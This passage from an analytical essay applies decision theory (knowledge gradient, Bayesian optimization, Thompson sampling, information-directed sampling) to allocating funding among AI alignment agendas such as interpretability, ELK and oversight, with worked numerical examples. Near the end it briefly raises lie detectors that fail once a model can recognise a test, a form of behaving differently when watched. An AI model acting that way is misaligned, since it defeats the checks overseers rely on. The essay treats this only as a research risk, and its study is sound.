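The tie between the funder's estimates for ELK and oversight matters even more. If the estimate for oversight were 6 instead of 5, the interpretability project would be worth 0.059 and a direct project 0.040. Exploratory projects are worth most when two agendas look about equally good, and a funder with a clear favourite should expect little value from them.

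Assuming the wrong correlation can do a lot of harm. Suppose the funder assumes 0.6, but interpretability and ELK are in fact unrelated. The funder runs the interpretability project, then invests in ELK after a good result and in oversight after a bad one. But a good result is no evidence about ELK, and a bad one is mild evidence against oversight, which the funder then invests in. The project therefore lowers the expected payoff by 0.071, when a direct project would have raised it by 0.319. The opposite mistake, ignoring a true correlation of 0.6, lowers the expected payoff by only 0.038, the difference between 0.357 and 0.319.

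Choosing the interpretability project when the correlation is 0 loses about ten times as much value as passing it over when the correlation is 0.6. A funder unsure which of the two values is right should therefore prefer that project only if at least 91% confident in 0.6. The experiments with secret-keeping models can't support that much confidence, since they don't show whether the correlation is 0.3 or 0.7.

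### Deciding what to do next

The funder should redo the calculation after every result. The table gives the value of each possible second project after an interpretability project returns a 5, which is better than expected, or a 2, which is exactly as expected.

| Project | Before any result | After a result of 5 | After a result of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.357 | 0.000 | 0.119 |
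| ELK | 0.319 | 0.006 | 0.248 |
| Oversight | 0.319 | 0.028 | 0.332 |

If the first project returns a 5, ELK leads oversight by 1.2 points, and a second project is worth less than a tenth of the first. If the funder runs one anyway, it should be on oversight, which is the runner-up and the agenda the funder is still most uncertain about. If the first project returns a 2, the estimates don't change, but the second project should still not be on interpretability, because the funder has already learned most of what it could from such projects.

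### When every estimate moves together

Suppose interpretability has a correlation of 0.6 with oversight as well as with ELK, as might happen if debate judges came to rely on lie detectors. The value of an interpretability project then falls from 0.357 to about 0.000002, even though its result would be good evidence about both of the leading agendas.

The lines for ELK and oversight are now identical, 5 + 1.073*Z*, so any result moves both by the same amount and leaves them tied. The project's only remaining value comes from the remote chance that interpretability overtakes them. Direct projects on ELK or oversight still score 0.319, because each can break the tie.

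This is an extreme case of a result Frazier and colleagues proved. If a project has no value, every line must have the same slope, so the project could only reveal a shift common to all the options. Such a shift doesn't help a decision-maker choose between them.

An interpretability project is almost worthless to a funder who must spend the money on one of the three agendas, but it is the best purchase available to a funder who can spend it elsewhere. Suppose the best use of the money outside the three agendas is certainly worth 5, whatever the interpretability result. A bad result now sends the funder to this outside option and a good one sends the funder to ELK or oversight. The project is therefore worth 1.073 × 0.399, or 0.428, which is more than a direct project on either ELK or oversight is worth.

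| Correlations of interpretability | Outside option | Interpretability project | Direct project on ELK or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.035 | 0.319 |
| 0.6 with ELK, 0.1 with oversight | None | 0.357 | 0.319 |
| 0.6 with both | None | 0.000 | 0.319 |
| 0.6 with both | Worth 5 | 0.428 | 0.319 |

The interpretability project beats a direct project only if the outside option is worth at least about 4.76, which is nearly as much as the agendas. If the outside option is worth 4, the interpretability project scores 0.10, and at 3 it scores 0.013. The outside option's value must also not depend on the same unknown. A bad interpretability result would lower the value of another white-box agenda along with the rest, but probably not the value of AI policy work or of keeping the money for later.

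### What the theorems guarantee

A funder who always runs the project with the highest knowledge gradient chooses each project as if it were the last before the main investment. This one-step rule is optimal by construction when exactly one project is left. Powell and Ryzhov add that it is optimal for any number of projects when there are only two options.

Frazier and colleagues also prove that, as the number of projects grows without limit, the expected payoff of the rule's final choice approaches that of someone who knew every payoff from the start. In rough outline, beliefs settle down as results accumulate. If the funder keeps returning to one agenda, there is eventually nothing more to learn from it, and its knowledge gradient falls towards zero. If some neglected project still had value, its knowledge gradient would eventually be the highest, and the funder would go back to it. So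 in the limit no project has any value, and by the result about common shifts, the funder then knows which agenda is best.

In practice, the rule starts with the options that look best, then moves to those with lower estimates and more uncertainty as the payoffs of the first group become well known. When beliefs are correlated, some agendas may never need direct study, because results from other agendas can reveal their payoffs.

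The long-run guarantee is weaker evidence than it seems, because dividing the projects equally among all the options also finds the best one eventually, and that can be a poor way to spend a small budget. Frazier and colleagues acknowledge this and treat convergence as a minimum requirement, a reassurance that the rule never gets stuck. They claim that, apart from how it breaks ties, the knowledge gradient is the only rule that is optimal for one project, finds the best option in the limit and applies the same criterion at every step.

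For the cases in between, they prove a limit on how much the rule can lose compared with the best possible plan. The loss is at most 0.399 times a sum with one term for each project after the next one. Each term is the widest gap between two slopes that any project could produce at that stage. In the running example with two projects to go, the limit is 0.65 points. Perfect knowledge of the payoffs of ELK and oversight would be worth only 1.13 points, so this is a weak guarantee, though the actual loss may be far smaller.

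### Comparisons with other rules

A funder could use a simpler rule, such as picking projects at random, or usually studying the current favourite and occasionally trying something else. Another rule, interval estimation, picks the option with the highest sum of its estimate and some multiple of its standard deviation. Powell and Ryzhov note that several such rules also find the best option in the end, but none is optimal for a single project. Powell writes in *The Knowledge Gradient*, an overview of his laboratory's work, that Frazier later proved interval estimation lacks the long-run guarantee.

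A more practical objection to these rules is that they need tuning. Powell and Ryzhov tuned interval estimation on nine test problems, and the best multiple ranged from 0.011 to 1.2. For a rival "upper confidence bound" rule, which adds a bonus to options that have had few tests, the best setting ranged from 0.00016 to 2,571. A company testing web pages can run enough tests to search for the right setting, but a funder with money for ten projects would have to rely on a simulator that resembled real research.

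The knowledge gradient has no such setting, but the funder still has to use judgement to estimate the prior means, the covariances and the noise. It did best in the tests by Mes and colleagues, but there it was given the true covariances.

The method has spread in fields where experiments are expensive, which is where Powell thinks it fits best. One project used a version of it to search 87,000 possible drug combinations with a few hundred experiments, and others applied it to materials science and the structure of RNA. These precedents are encouraging, but a chemist can measure how well a compound performs and correct a bad prior within weeks, and an alignment funder can't.

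### Projects that cost different amounts

The knowledge gradient does not account for a project's cost. The usual remedy is to divide it by the cost and run the project with the highest value per dollar. In the running example, the interpretability project is worth 12% more than a direct one, so the direct project becomes the better choice if the interpretability project costs over 12% more. Adding one engineer to the interpretability team could be enough to exceed that margin.

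Ranking projects by value divided by cost is sensible when the budget covers many projects, but it can go wrong when the budget covers only a few. Suppose a funder has a budget of 10 and can choose between a small project that costs 1 and is worth 0.05, and a large one that costs 10 and is worth 0.35. Neither is worth repeating. The small project has the higher ratio, but after paying for it the funder can't afford the large one, and ends up with 0.05 instead of 0.35.

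The funder also can't use the ratio to decide when to stop, since some project always has the highest ratio. That decision requires value and cost to be in the same unit. If a funder would pay $1 million for one extra point of payoff, the interpretability project is worth up to $357,000.

### Earning while learning

So far an exploratory project has had no payoff of its own. Sometimes it does, for example when small grants directly produce useful safety tools. Ryzhov, Powell and Frazier (2012) adapted the rule to such problems in *The Knowledge Gradient Algorithm for a General Class of Online Learning Problems*, which Powell says took only a trivial modification. With *m* decisions still to come after the present one, the funder chooses the agenda with the highest

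*μ*<sub>*x*</sub> + *m* × *ν*<sub>*x*</sub>

The first term is the choice's expected payoff now. The second is the total improvement from the new knowledge, assuming that the funder collects it in each remaining round.

With ten decisions left, interpretability scores 2 + 10 × 0.357, or 5.6, while ELK and oversight each score 8.2. Interpretability is slightly more informative, but this outweighs the 3 points the funder gives up by choosing it only if 80 or more decisions remain. So whether the funder's projects have any direct value can matter more than the exact correlations. The original version is right for short pilots that reduce very little risk.

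### Projects too small to change a decision

Early in an agenda, an additional project often adds more value than the first one did. In the readable-representations example, a single ELK project is worth nothing, because interpretability stays in the lead even if the project disappoints. Suppose the projects fail independently, given whether representations are readable. Two disappointments then lower the estimate for interpretability only to 3.85, which is still above the 3.5 for oversight, but three lower it to 3.37, and the funder switches. Two projects are therefore also worth 0, while three together are worth 0.061.

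A funder who scored projects one at a time and had only ELK projects to choose from would never fund any. The long-run guarantee doesn't apply here because it depends on the normal model, in which a result surprising enough to change the funder's decision is always possible.

Values in the normal model are never exactly zero, but they can be close to it. The next table uses the running example, but with the estimate for oversight changed to 7, so ELK is 2 points behind. It shows what a series of ELK projects is worth when the funder commits to all of them in advance.

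| Number of ELK projects | Total value | Value per project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| 2 | 0.0115 | 0.0057 |
| 4 | 0.0368 | 0.0092 |
| 8 | 0.0727 | 0.0091 |
| 16 | 0.1072 | 0.0067 |

As the number of projects grows, their total value follows an S-curve, almost flat at first, then steep, then flat again. Suppose each project costs the equivalent of 0.005 points. One project isn't worth its cost, but eight cost 0.04 and are worth 0.073. The funder can also stop after a few poor results, which makes planning for eight somewhat better than that.

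There is no S-curve when the two leading agendas are tied. In the original running example, one ELK project is worth 0.319, two are worth 0.419 and four are worth 0.525, so returns diminish from the start. Any gap between the leaders creates a flat stretch, but a single project with little noise can be informative enough to get past it. Powell and Ryzhov plot a low-noise and a high-noise curve for an option that is 5 points behind, and call only the high-noise one an S-curve. But their low-noise curve begins at one experiment. By their formula, the first experiment adds about 9 millionths of a point and the second about 29 millionths, so the low-noise curve has a short flat stretch too. They also note that the S-curve always arises when an experiment can only succeed or fail, as when a new player is judged by whether the team wins a game. Many research pilots report their results as success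 or failure.

Economists have known since Radner and Stiglitz (1984) that the value of information need not show diminishing returns. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, argues that whether it does depends on how one measures the amount of information. One natural measure gives diminishing returns everywhere, and another, chosen to be unfavourable, almost never does. But funders pay for projects, and the S-curve in the number of projects remains whichever measure is used. Bikhchandani and Mamer (2013), in *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss*, note that the lack of diminishing returns makes it harder to divide up a research budget, and that plausible general results turn out to be false, so theorists have to limit themselves to particular kinds of decision.

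Powell and Ryzhov's remedy is to score a series of projects together. For each agenda, the funder finds the number of projects with the highest average value per project and uses that average as the agenda's score. In the table above, the average peaks at about 0.0095 with five or six projects, which is six times the score of a single project. This works only if the budget covers that many projects, and a funder who can afford only two ELK projects should use the average for two. Another version treats the next project as several times as precise as it is and chooses the multiple by simulation, which brings back the tuning that the knowledge gradient was supposed to avoid.

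The S-curve also makes it unwise to spread a small budget thinly. Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, find that with many identical options it is often better to ignore some than to test them all equally. Powell and Ryzhov reproduce one of their cases, with 50 tests available for up to 50 options. When the tests are accurate, it is best to test every option once. When the noise variance is 16, it is best to test only eight options, chosen arbitrarily. If the prior variance of each payoff is 1, testing those eight gives an expected gain of 0.75, compared with 0.55 for testing all 50 once.

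An alignment funder with about 70 agendas to choose from and money for perhaps ten pilots is in a similar position, but the agendas differ and their payoffs aren't independent. The funder can therefore do better than choosing arbitrarily by favouring agendas that already look promising and those whose results would also shift the estimates for unfunded agendas.

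## Bayesian optimization when there are many possible projects

A funder who decides to explore interpretability still has to choose a particular project. With six methods, five model sizes, two levels of access (white-box or black-box) and eight assumptions to test, there are up to 480 variants. Ten pilots would leave at least 470 untried, and a full covariance matrix would need 114,960 correlations.

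Engineers and chemists face the same difficulty when they search for a good material or drug, and many use Bayesian optimization. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes it as a cycle between two components. A surrogate model predicts how well each untried option would do and how uncertain that prediction is. An acquisition function uses these predictions to choose the next experiment, and the result of that experiment is used to update the surrogate. The worked examples below use invented numbers to apply this method to alignment projects.

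### Turning features into correlations

The most common surrogate is a Gaussian process. It is the multivariate normal model from before, except that the funder no longer writes down the covariances. A function called a kernel calculates them from the features of each pair of projects. *Efficient computation of the Knowledge Gradient for Bayesian Optimization* (2022) lists the squared-exponential kernel as a common choice:

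*k*(*x*, *x*′) = *σ*<sup>2</sup> × exp(−½ × Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x*′<sub>*i*</sub>)<sup>2</sup> / *ℓ*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>2</sup>)

Here *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the value of feature *i* for one project and *x*′<sub>*i*</sub> its value for the other, and *σ*<sup>2</sup> is the variance of each payoff. The length scale *ℓ*<sub>*i*</sub> sets how far apart two projects can be on feature *i* before one project's payoff is little help in predicting the other's. If two projects differ by one length scale on a single feature, their payoffs have a correlation of 0.61. The correlation falls to 0.14 at two length scales and 0.01 at three.

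The funder can measure model size in tenfold steps. Methods and assumptions aren't numerical, so the simplest approach is to count the difference between two projects on each as 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. The funder then needs only four length scales and one variance instead of 114,960 correlations, but an error in any of those five numbers affects the whole matrix.

### Predicting an untried project

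Suppose the funder has run two pilots on lie detection. Project A used a probe on a model with 7 billion parameters and scored 7. Project B used a sparse autoencoder on a model with 700 billion parameters and scored 3. The funder wants to predict the payoff of project C, which would use the probe on a model with 70 billion parameters. All three projects are white-box and test the same assumption. Each project's payoff is the value of putting the main budget into that kind of detector for models of that size. Before the pilots, every payoff had a mean and variance of 4. The noise variance is 1 and all length scales are 1.

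A and C differ by one step in size, so their covariance is 4 × exp(−½), or 2.43. B and C also differ by one step in size but use different methods, so their covariance is 4 × exp(−1), or 1.47. A and B are two steps apart in size and use different methods, so their covariance is 4 × exp(−2.5), or 0.33.

The prediction gives each earlier result a weight. To find the weights, the funder solves one equation for each result:

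5*w*<sub>A</sub> + 0.33*w*<sub>B</sub> = 2.43

0.33*w*<sub>A</sub> + 5*w*<sub>B</sub> = 1.47

Each 5 is the payoff variance of 4 plus the noise variance of 1. The solution is *w*<sub>A</sub> = 0.468 and *w*<sub>B</sub> = 0.264. With *μ*<sub>0</sub> for the prior mean and *k*<sub>*i*</sub> for the covariance between the untried project and tried project *i*, the general formulas are:

*μ*(*x*) = *μ*<sub>0</sub> + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub> × (*y*<sub>*i*</sub> − *μ*<sub>0</sub>)

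*s*<sup>2</sup>(*x*) = *σ*<sup>2</sup> − Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub> × *k*<sub>*i*</sub>

The estimate for C is therefore 4 + 0.468 × 3 − 0.264 × 1 = 5.14, with a variance of 4 − 0.468 × 2.43 − 0.264 × 1.47 = 2.48. The results from A and B have reduced the variance for C by 38% before anyone has run it. The funder would get the same answer by applying the earlier updating formulas to A's result and then to B's.

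Project D is a debate experiment on a 70-billion-parameter model. It differs from A and B in method, access and assumption, and by one step in size, so its correlation with each is only 0.14. Its estimate is 4.20, with a variance of 3.89, hardly different from the prior.

### Scoring the next project

Expected improvement is the average amount by which a project's payoff exceeds the best current estimate, *μ*\*, counting any shortfall as zero:

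EI(*x*) = *s*(*x*) × *f*((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*\*) / *s*(*x*))

The function *f* is the one in the knowledge gradient formula. The upper-confidence-bound rule is simpler, and in this setting it is the same as interval estimation:

UCB(*x*) = *μ*(*x*) + *κ* × *s*(*x*)

A larger *κ* favours uncertain projects. The table applies both rules to the four projects, with the knowledge gradient for comparison.

| Project | Estimate | Standard deviation | Expected improvement | UCB, *κ* = 1 | UCB, *κ* = 2 | UCB, *κ* = 3 | Knowledge gradient |
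|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (tried) | 6.38 | 0.89 | 0.357 | 7.28 | 8.17 | 9.07 | 0.000 |
| B (tried) | 3.24 | 0.89 | 0.000 | 4.13 | 5.03 | 5.92 | 0.000 |
| C | 5.14 | 1.57 | 0.192 | 6.71 | 8.29 | 9.86 | 0.066 |
| D | 4.20 | 1.97 | 0.134 | 6.18 | 8.15 | 10.12 | 0.083 |

The upper-confidence-bound rule chooses A, C or D depending on whether *κ* is 1, 2 or 3, so the tuning problem arises here too. Expected improvement favours repeating A, which is wasteful because A would remain the best choice after almost any result. The formula counts good news about A as an improvement even though the funder would invest in A anyway.

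Expected improvement measures how far one project's payoff might exceed the current best, while the knowledge gradient measures how a noisy result would change the final choice among all projects. According to *Bayesian optimization for materials design* (2015), the two rules are identical when results have no noise and the final choice must be a project already tried. Engineers running a deterministic simulation are in roughly that position. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) generalises expected improvement to noisy experiments. Both expected improvement and the upper confidence bound score a project only on its own payoff, so they can overlook a project whose value lies in what it reveals about others.

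Frazier considers Bayesian optimization best suited to problems with fewer than 20 continuous features, where each evaluation takes minutes or hours. A pilot takes months, so a funder may finish with ten results. That is too few to estimate several length scales reliably, so the funder has to set them by judgement.

### Cheap stand-in experiments

Funders want a lie detector that works on more than toy models, but an experiment on a toy model takes few resources and gives some information about larger ones. The experiments with planted secrets are also proxies. Frazier's tutorial covers this under multi-fidelity and multi-information-source optimization, in which the experimenter can choose between a measurement that takes many resources and others that take fewer but may be biased.

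In a simple model, the stand-in's result is *y* = *θ* + *δ* + *ε*, where *δ* is the bias and *ε* is noise that changes from run to run. The bias stays the same however often researchers repeat the experiment. If the funder expects planted secrets to be easier to read than natural ones, *δ* has a positive mean. The funder should subtract this mean from *y*, but the uncertainty about *δ* remains.

Suppose the payoff has variance 4. A direct project costs 10 and has noise variance 1, while a stand-in costs 1 and has noise variance 1 and bias variance 3.

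| What the funder runs | Cost | Variance left |
|---|---|---|
| One stand-in | 1 | 2.00 |
| Ten runs of the same stand-in | 10 | 1.75 |
| One direct project | 10 | 0.80 |
| Ten different stand-ins with independent biases | 10 | 0.36 |
| One stand-in, then one direct project | 11 | 0.67 |

The first stand-in halves the variance for a tenth of the cost of a direct project. Repeating it adds almost nothing, since even unlimited runs would leave a variance of 1.71. Ten stand-ins with unrelated errors would beat the direct project, but assuming unrelated errors is optimistic for alignment. Experiments with planted behaviours mostly use light fine-tuning, so they may all be wrong for the same reason.

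The harm from a bias also depends on whether it differs between projects. If small models make every technique look 2 points better, the ranking doesn't change, and the bias matters only when the funder compares the techniques with an outside option. A bias that favours some techniques is more dangerous because it can change the ranking. For example, the unnaturally concentrated secrets that Cywiński and colleagues warned about would inflate the results of white-box tools more than those of prefilling. A few direct projects on techniques that also have stand-in results would help the funder estimate such a bias and correct the other predictions.

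### How far from existing knowledge to work

Economists have used the same mathematics to ask how novel a research project should be. In *A Quest for Knowledge*, Carnehl and Schneider (2025) place research questions on a line and assume that their answers follow a Brownian path, a continuous random curve. Neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers, so each discovery makes conjectures about nearby questions more precise.

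A Brownian path is a Gaussian process with a different kernel. Between two known answers, the best conjecture lies on the straight line joining them. The answer to a question at distance *d* from one end of a gap of length *X* has variance *d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*. Beyond the last known answer, the best conjecture is that answer, and the variance is the distance from it. With known answers at 0 and 6, the answer at 2 has variance 2 × 4/6, or 1.33. If only the answer at 0 were known, the variance would be 2.

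In the model, society uses a conjecture only if its variance is below a tolerance *q*, and gains 1 − variance/*q* from each question it acts on. Existing knowledge is therefore useful up to a distance *q* past the frontier. A discovery at a distance *d* past the frontier, up to 4*q*, adds a value of

*V* = *d* − *d*<sup>2</sup>/(6*q*)

This is 0.83*q* for a step of *q*, 1.33*q* for a step of 2*q*, 1.5*q* for 3*q* and 1.33*q* again for 4*q*. The best step is three times as far as existing knowledge reaches. Going further covers more questions but leaves the conjectures in between too vague. In a 2022 draft, Carnehl and Schneider calculate that filling a gap is worth more than moving the frontier when the gap is longer than about 4.3*q*, and that gaps of about 6.2*q* are the most valuable to fill.

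Left to themselves, the researchers in the model work too close to what is known. They supply the search effort themselves, and the effort needed rises with the variance of the conjecture, so they take steps of between 2*q* and 3*q* and fail more often than is socially optimal. Carnehl and Schneider show that a funder can sometimes do better by paying for a "moonshot", a discovery more than 3*q* away. If the moonshot succeeds at a distance of 6*q*, the next researcher can work at the midpoint, where the variance is 1.5*q*. A step of 3*q* past the frontier would have a variance of 3*q*, so the moonshot halves the effort needed for a given chance of success.

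Moonshots are worthwhile only if the funder is patient and research costs are intermediate. If research is very expensive, the follow-up work will probably fail. If research is free, two steps of 3*q* add 1.5*q* each, while a leap of 6*q* adds about 1.15*q* and filling the midpoint adds 1.85*q*. Both routes end with the same knowledge, but the two steps deliver more of it early. Gans (2026) proves in *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge* that without research costs, over two periods, a planner would never leap ahead and then fill in the gap. He stresses this limit because people often cite the model as a general case for moonshots.

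In the model, if the researchers who follow a moonshot get stuck and the funder rarely gets a chance to intervene, then under fairly favourable conditions the funder does better to finish connecting the old moonshot to existing work than to launch another. By the same logic, an alignment funder who had paid for a striking result on a frontier model might next pay for the intermediate experiments that link it to work on small models.

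This advice serves a different goal from the knowledge gradient. Carnehl and Schneider's society wants good conjectures about every question, whereas the alignment funder wants to find the best agenda and can remain ignorant about the rest. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the same distinction between Bayesian optimization, which mainly seeks an optimum, and active learning, which chooses experiments to reduce uncertainty. Carnehl and Schneider's model fits a funder who wants to understand how alignment techniques fail in general better than one choosing a single main investment.

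Carnehl and Schneider say their line of questions represents a single mature discipline. Their example is protein folding, where biologists could in principle order a protein family by sequence similarity. More than 150,000 known structures guide predictions about the others. Alignment research has no comparable record and no agreed measure of distance between questions, so a funder can't check whether a proposal is 2*q* or 6*q* from existing work.

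### Drug discovery and AI research systems

In chemistry, it is clear which features of a compound matter. Negoescu, Frazier and Powell (2011) used the knowledge gradient to choose which compounds to test from the 87,000 candidates mentioned earlier. Powell credits Negoescu with introducing its linear belief model, in which a compound's performance is a weighted sum of its features. Suppose a molecule has five sites, each of which can hold one of ten chemical groups. There are 100,000 possible molecules but only 50 contributions to learn, and each test gives evidence about five of them. The model would overrate a molecule containing two groups that work well separately but badly together.

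A Gaussian process is not always the best surrogate, even in chemistry. *Practical Bayesian Optimization for Scientific Discovery* compared surrogates on 61 prediction tasks involving proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules. Neural networks paired with Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible set of payoffs from the current beliefs and tests the option with the highest payoff in that draw, consistently beat Gaussian processes. Smaller batches also found more of the top candidates on the same budget, presumably because each batch could use the results of the previous one. A funder with money for ten pilots has a similar reason to run them in rounds rather than all at once.

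Since 2025, AI systems have begun to choose among research ideas in this way. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepScientist*, built a system that tries to improve on published machine-learning methods. A language model proposes ideas, and another model reads the record of past findings and scores each idea from 0 to 100 for utility (*v*<sub>u</sub>), quality (*v*<sub>q</sub>) and exploration value (*v*<sub>e</sub>). The system tests the idea with the highest

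*w*<sub>u</sub>*v*<sub>u</sub> + *w*<sub>q</sub>*v*<sub>q</sub> + *κv*<sub>e</sub>

A coding agent implements the chosen idea, and only ideas that beat the existing method go on to further experiments. The initial scores stand in for running the experiment and take far fewer resources. Weng and colleagues call the formula an upper confidence bound, but *v*<sub>e</sub> is a score from a language model, not a standard deviation calculated from data, so it won't necessarily fall as evidence accumulates.

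In a month on 16 graphics processors, DeepScientist generated about 5,000 ideas and tested about 1,100, of which 21 (1.9%) made progress. On one benchmark, it raised accuracy at identifying which AI agent caused a group's failure from 16.7% to 47.5%. On a second task, speeding up language models, the gain was only 1.9%. Three human experts checked DeepScientist's outputs, so it was not quite autonomous.

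There is decent evidence that choosing ideas helped. Weng and colleagues also tested 100 random ideas on each of the three tasks and report a success rate of effectively zero. If selection made no difference, those 300 ideas should have produced about six successes, and the chance of none would be less than 1%. However, some of DeepScientist's successes built on earlier ones, so part of the advantage may come from following up what worked rather than from scoring new ideas well.

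Experts examined 300 failed trials and found that about 60% had stopped early because of implementation errors, so those trials provide almost no evidence about the ideas they were meant to test. Weng and colleagues conclude that the approach suits tasks with fast feedback and is currently impractical for expensive ones, such as training large models from scratch. An alignment funder choosing ten pilots could not tolerate a failure rate of 98%.

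Another risk of DeepScientist's memory is that an early finding could influence many scores before it is found to be wrong. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents with long-term memory, notes that nobody has tested whether the system can recover from this. With a Gaussian process, the funder can easily handle a retraction by deleting the result and recalculating. Undoing the influence of a false finding on a language model's judgement is harder, especially if the system has generated new ideas from it.

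A more recent system, described in *Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026), keeps the statistical surrogate. A language model proposes candidates, and a Bayesian surrogate fitted to real results predicts their value and uncertainty. The paper reports a 2.4 times larger reduction in a small language model's error than a system without the surrogate. On a molecule-design task with several objectives, the system scored 62% higher than the language model alone and 63% higher than classical Bayesian optimization. On antibody design, the system with a weak language model was only competitive with a specialised method. These are the developers' own comparisons in an initial release, on tasks where a computer or simulation can score each candidate.

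### When features mislead

The easiest features to record, such as a project's agenda, may have little to do with payoffs. Text similarity has the same weakness, since two proposals can both describe probes for detecting lies while testing quite different assumptions. The assumption a project tests is probably the most useful feature, but somebody has to identify it. *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) describes a research system that does something similar. It stores its experiments as a tree and separately pools the evidence for and against each claim about why a design works, so experiments from different branches can bear on the same claim.

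Even with the right features, predictions are misleading if the length scales are wrong. In the lie-detection example, the funder assumed a length scale of 1 for model size, which gave A and C a correlation of 0.61. If payoffs change twice as fast with size, the true correlation is 0.14. A funder who used only A's result to predict C would then report a variance of 2.82, but the average squared error would be 4.65, compared with 4.00 if the funder ignored A's result.

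The squared-exponential kernel also assumes that payoffs change smoothly. A lie detector might work on every model up to a certain size and fail completely on the first one that can recognise a test. Results from the smaller models would make the funder more confident just before the failure. A funder who suspects such a threshold should add a feature for it, such as whether the model can recognise a test, even though that is harder to measure than size.

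Some projects can't be described using the existing features. Yu and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about known options from ignorance of options that the search has never considered, and warn that a surrogate's predictions aren't calibrated outside the range it can model. The surrogate might assign a proposal based on a new idea the prior mean and variance, as it nearly did for project D, but those figures describe a typical project of the kinds already on the list. Ranking the 480 variants also can't generate new ones, so a funder still needs people to propose new kinds of project.

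A funder can check the kernel without running new pilots by hiding each completed pilot's result and predicting it from the others. If the model is right, about 95% of results should fall within two predicted standard deviations of their predictions. If the errors were actually twice as large as predicted, two or more of ten results would fall outside that range 88% of the time, treating the checks as independent, compared with 7% for a correct model. The check would miss a bias that affected all ten pilots equally, because it compares results only with each other.

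## Projects worth doing only for what they reveal

Expected improvement, the upper confidence bound and Thompson sampling can all fail to select a project that cannot itself be the best investment but would show which other project is.

### An option that cannot win but finds the winner

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which one of *k* options always yields a reward of 1 and the rest yield 0, with each equally likely to be the winner. An additional option, numbered 0, yields 1/(2*θ*), where *θ* is the number of the winner, so its reward is 0.5 if the winner is option 1 and 0.05 if the winner is option 10. Option 0 never has the highest reward, but trying it once reveals which option does.

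Thompson sampling, first proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, takes one random draw from the current beliefs and picks the option that is best under that draw. Each option's chance of being picked therefore equals its probability of being the best. Suppose one option has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, another in 400 of 1,000, and a third in 2 of 5. Thompson sampling would pick them about 82%, 0% and 18% of the time. It still tests the third option because five trials are too few to rule out that it is better than the first.

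In the example with *k* = 10, every draw makes one of the untried options the winner, never option 0, so Thompson sampling tries the ten options one at a time and reaches the winner on try 5.5 on average. A player who starts with option 0 always reaches the winner on the second try. With 70 options, Thompson sampling takes 35.5 tries on average, and the player who starts with option 0 still takes 2.

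Option 0 also has an average payoff of 0.146, compared with 0.1 for each of the others, so even a player with no interest in learning would choose it. The example is more relevant to research funding if option 0 has a payoff of zero, like a short pilot that reduces no risk by itself. A player who looked only at immediate payoffs would then avoid it, though it would be just as useful for learning.

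Real pilots are less reliable than option 0. Suppose the revealing project points to the winner half the time and to a random loser otherwise. A player who tries the indicated option next, and then the others if it fails, reaches the winner on try 4.5 on average, which still beats Thompson sampling. The project saves tries on average if it is right more than 30% of the time.

Confidence-bound rules fail for the same reason. They choose the option with the highest plausible payoff, which is 1 for any untried option and at most 0.5 for option 0.

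The same thing can happen with research agendas. In the readable-representations example, white-box ELK was worth 1 point less than interpretability whether or not representations were readable, so it could never be the best investment. Suppose an ELK pilot were nevertheless the better test of readability, giving a misleading result 5% of the time compared with 20% for an interpretability pilot. The ELK pilot would raise the expected payoff of the main investment by 0.60 and the interpretability pilot by 0.15. Thompson sampling and the confidence-bound rules would still never run it. (These numbers are illustrative.)

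Russo and Van Roy (2017) admit in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* that the example with option 0 is somewhat contrived. But the weakness also appears in a standard problem, the linear bandit, in which each option's payoff is a weighted sum of its known features and the weights are unknown. *Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling* (Kirschner, Lattimore and colleagues, 2020) points out that the most efficient way to find the best option there can be to try one known to be worse. It cites a 2017 proof by Lattimore and Szepesvári that neither confidence-bound rules nor Thompson sampling is optimal in the long run for such problems.

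### Information-directed sampling

Russo and Van Roy's remedy is information-directed sampling, which weighs what a choice costs against what it teaches. For a choice *π*, which may be a random mix of options, they calculate

*Ψ*(*π*) = *Δ*(*π*)<sup>2</sup> / *g*(*π*)

and pick the *π* with the lowest value. *Δ* is the expected loss, meaning how much less the choice pays on average than the best option would. *g* is the expected information about which option is best. It is the average fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals ln *k* nats when *k* options are equally likely to be the best.

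With ten equally likely options, the entropy starts at ln 10, or 2.303 nats. Trying one of the ten succeeds a tenth of the time, and success leaves no uncertainty. Failure leaves nine candidates and an entropy of ln 9, or 2.197 nats. The average entropy after the trial is 0.9 × 2.197 = 1.977 nats, so the trial removes 0.325 nats on average. Option 0 removes all 2.303 nats.

| Choice | Expected loss | Information (nats) | Squared loss divided by information |
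|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the ten options | 0.900 | 0.325 | 2.49 |
| Option 0, paying 1/(2*θ*) | 0.854 | 2.303 | 0.32 |
| Option 0, paying nothing | 1.000 | 2.303 | 0.43 |

Information-directed sampling starts with option 0 in either version, and no mix of option 0 with the others does better. The knowledge gradient would also start with option 0.

Sometimes the ratio is lowest when the player mixes projects. Suppose the current favourite has an expected loss of 0.4 and gives no information, while a revealing project has an expected loss of 1. The ratio is lowest when the player picks the revealing project two thirds of the time. That share is the same whether the revealing project gives 2 nats of information or 0.02, because all the information comes from it. Russo and Van Roy prove that the best mix never needs more than two options.

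Pilots seldom produce value directly, so the expected loss doesn't help choose between them. For such problems, Russo and Van Roy suggest picking whatever gives the most information about which option is best. If pilots differ in cost, a natural extension is to compare information per dollar, which has the same drawbacks as any other ratio of value to cost.

#### Ruling out half the candidates

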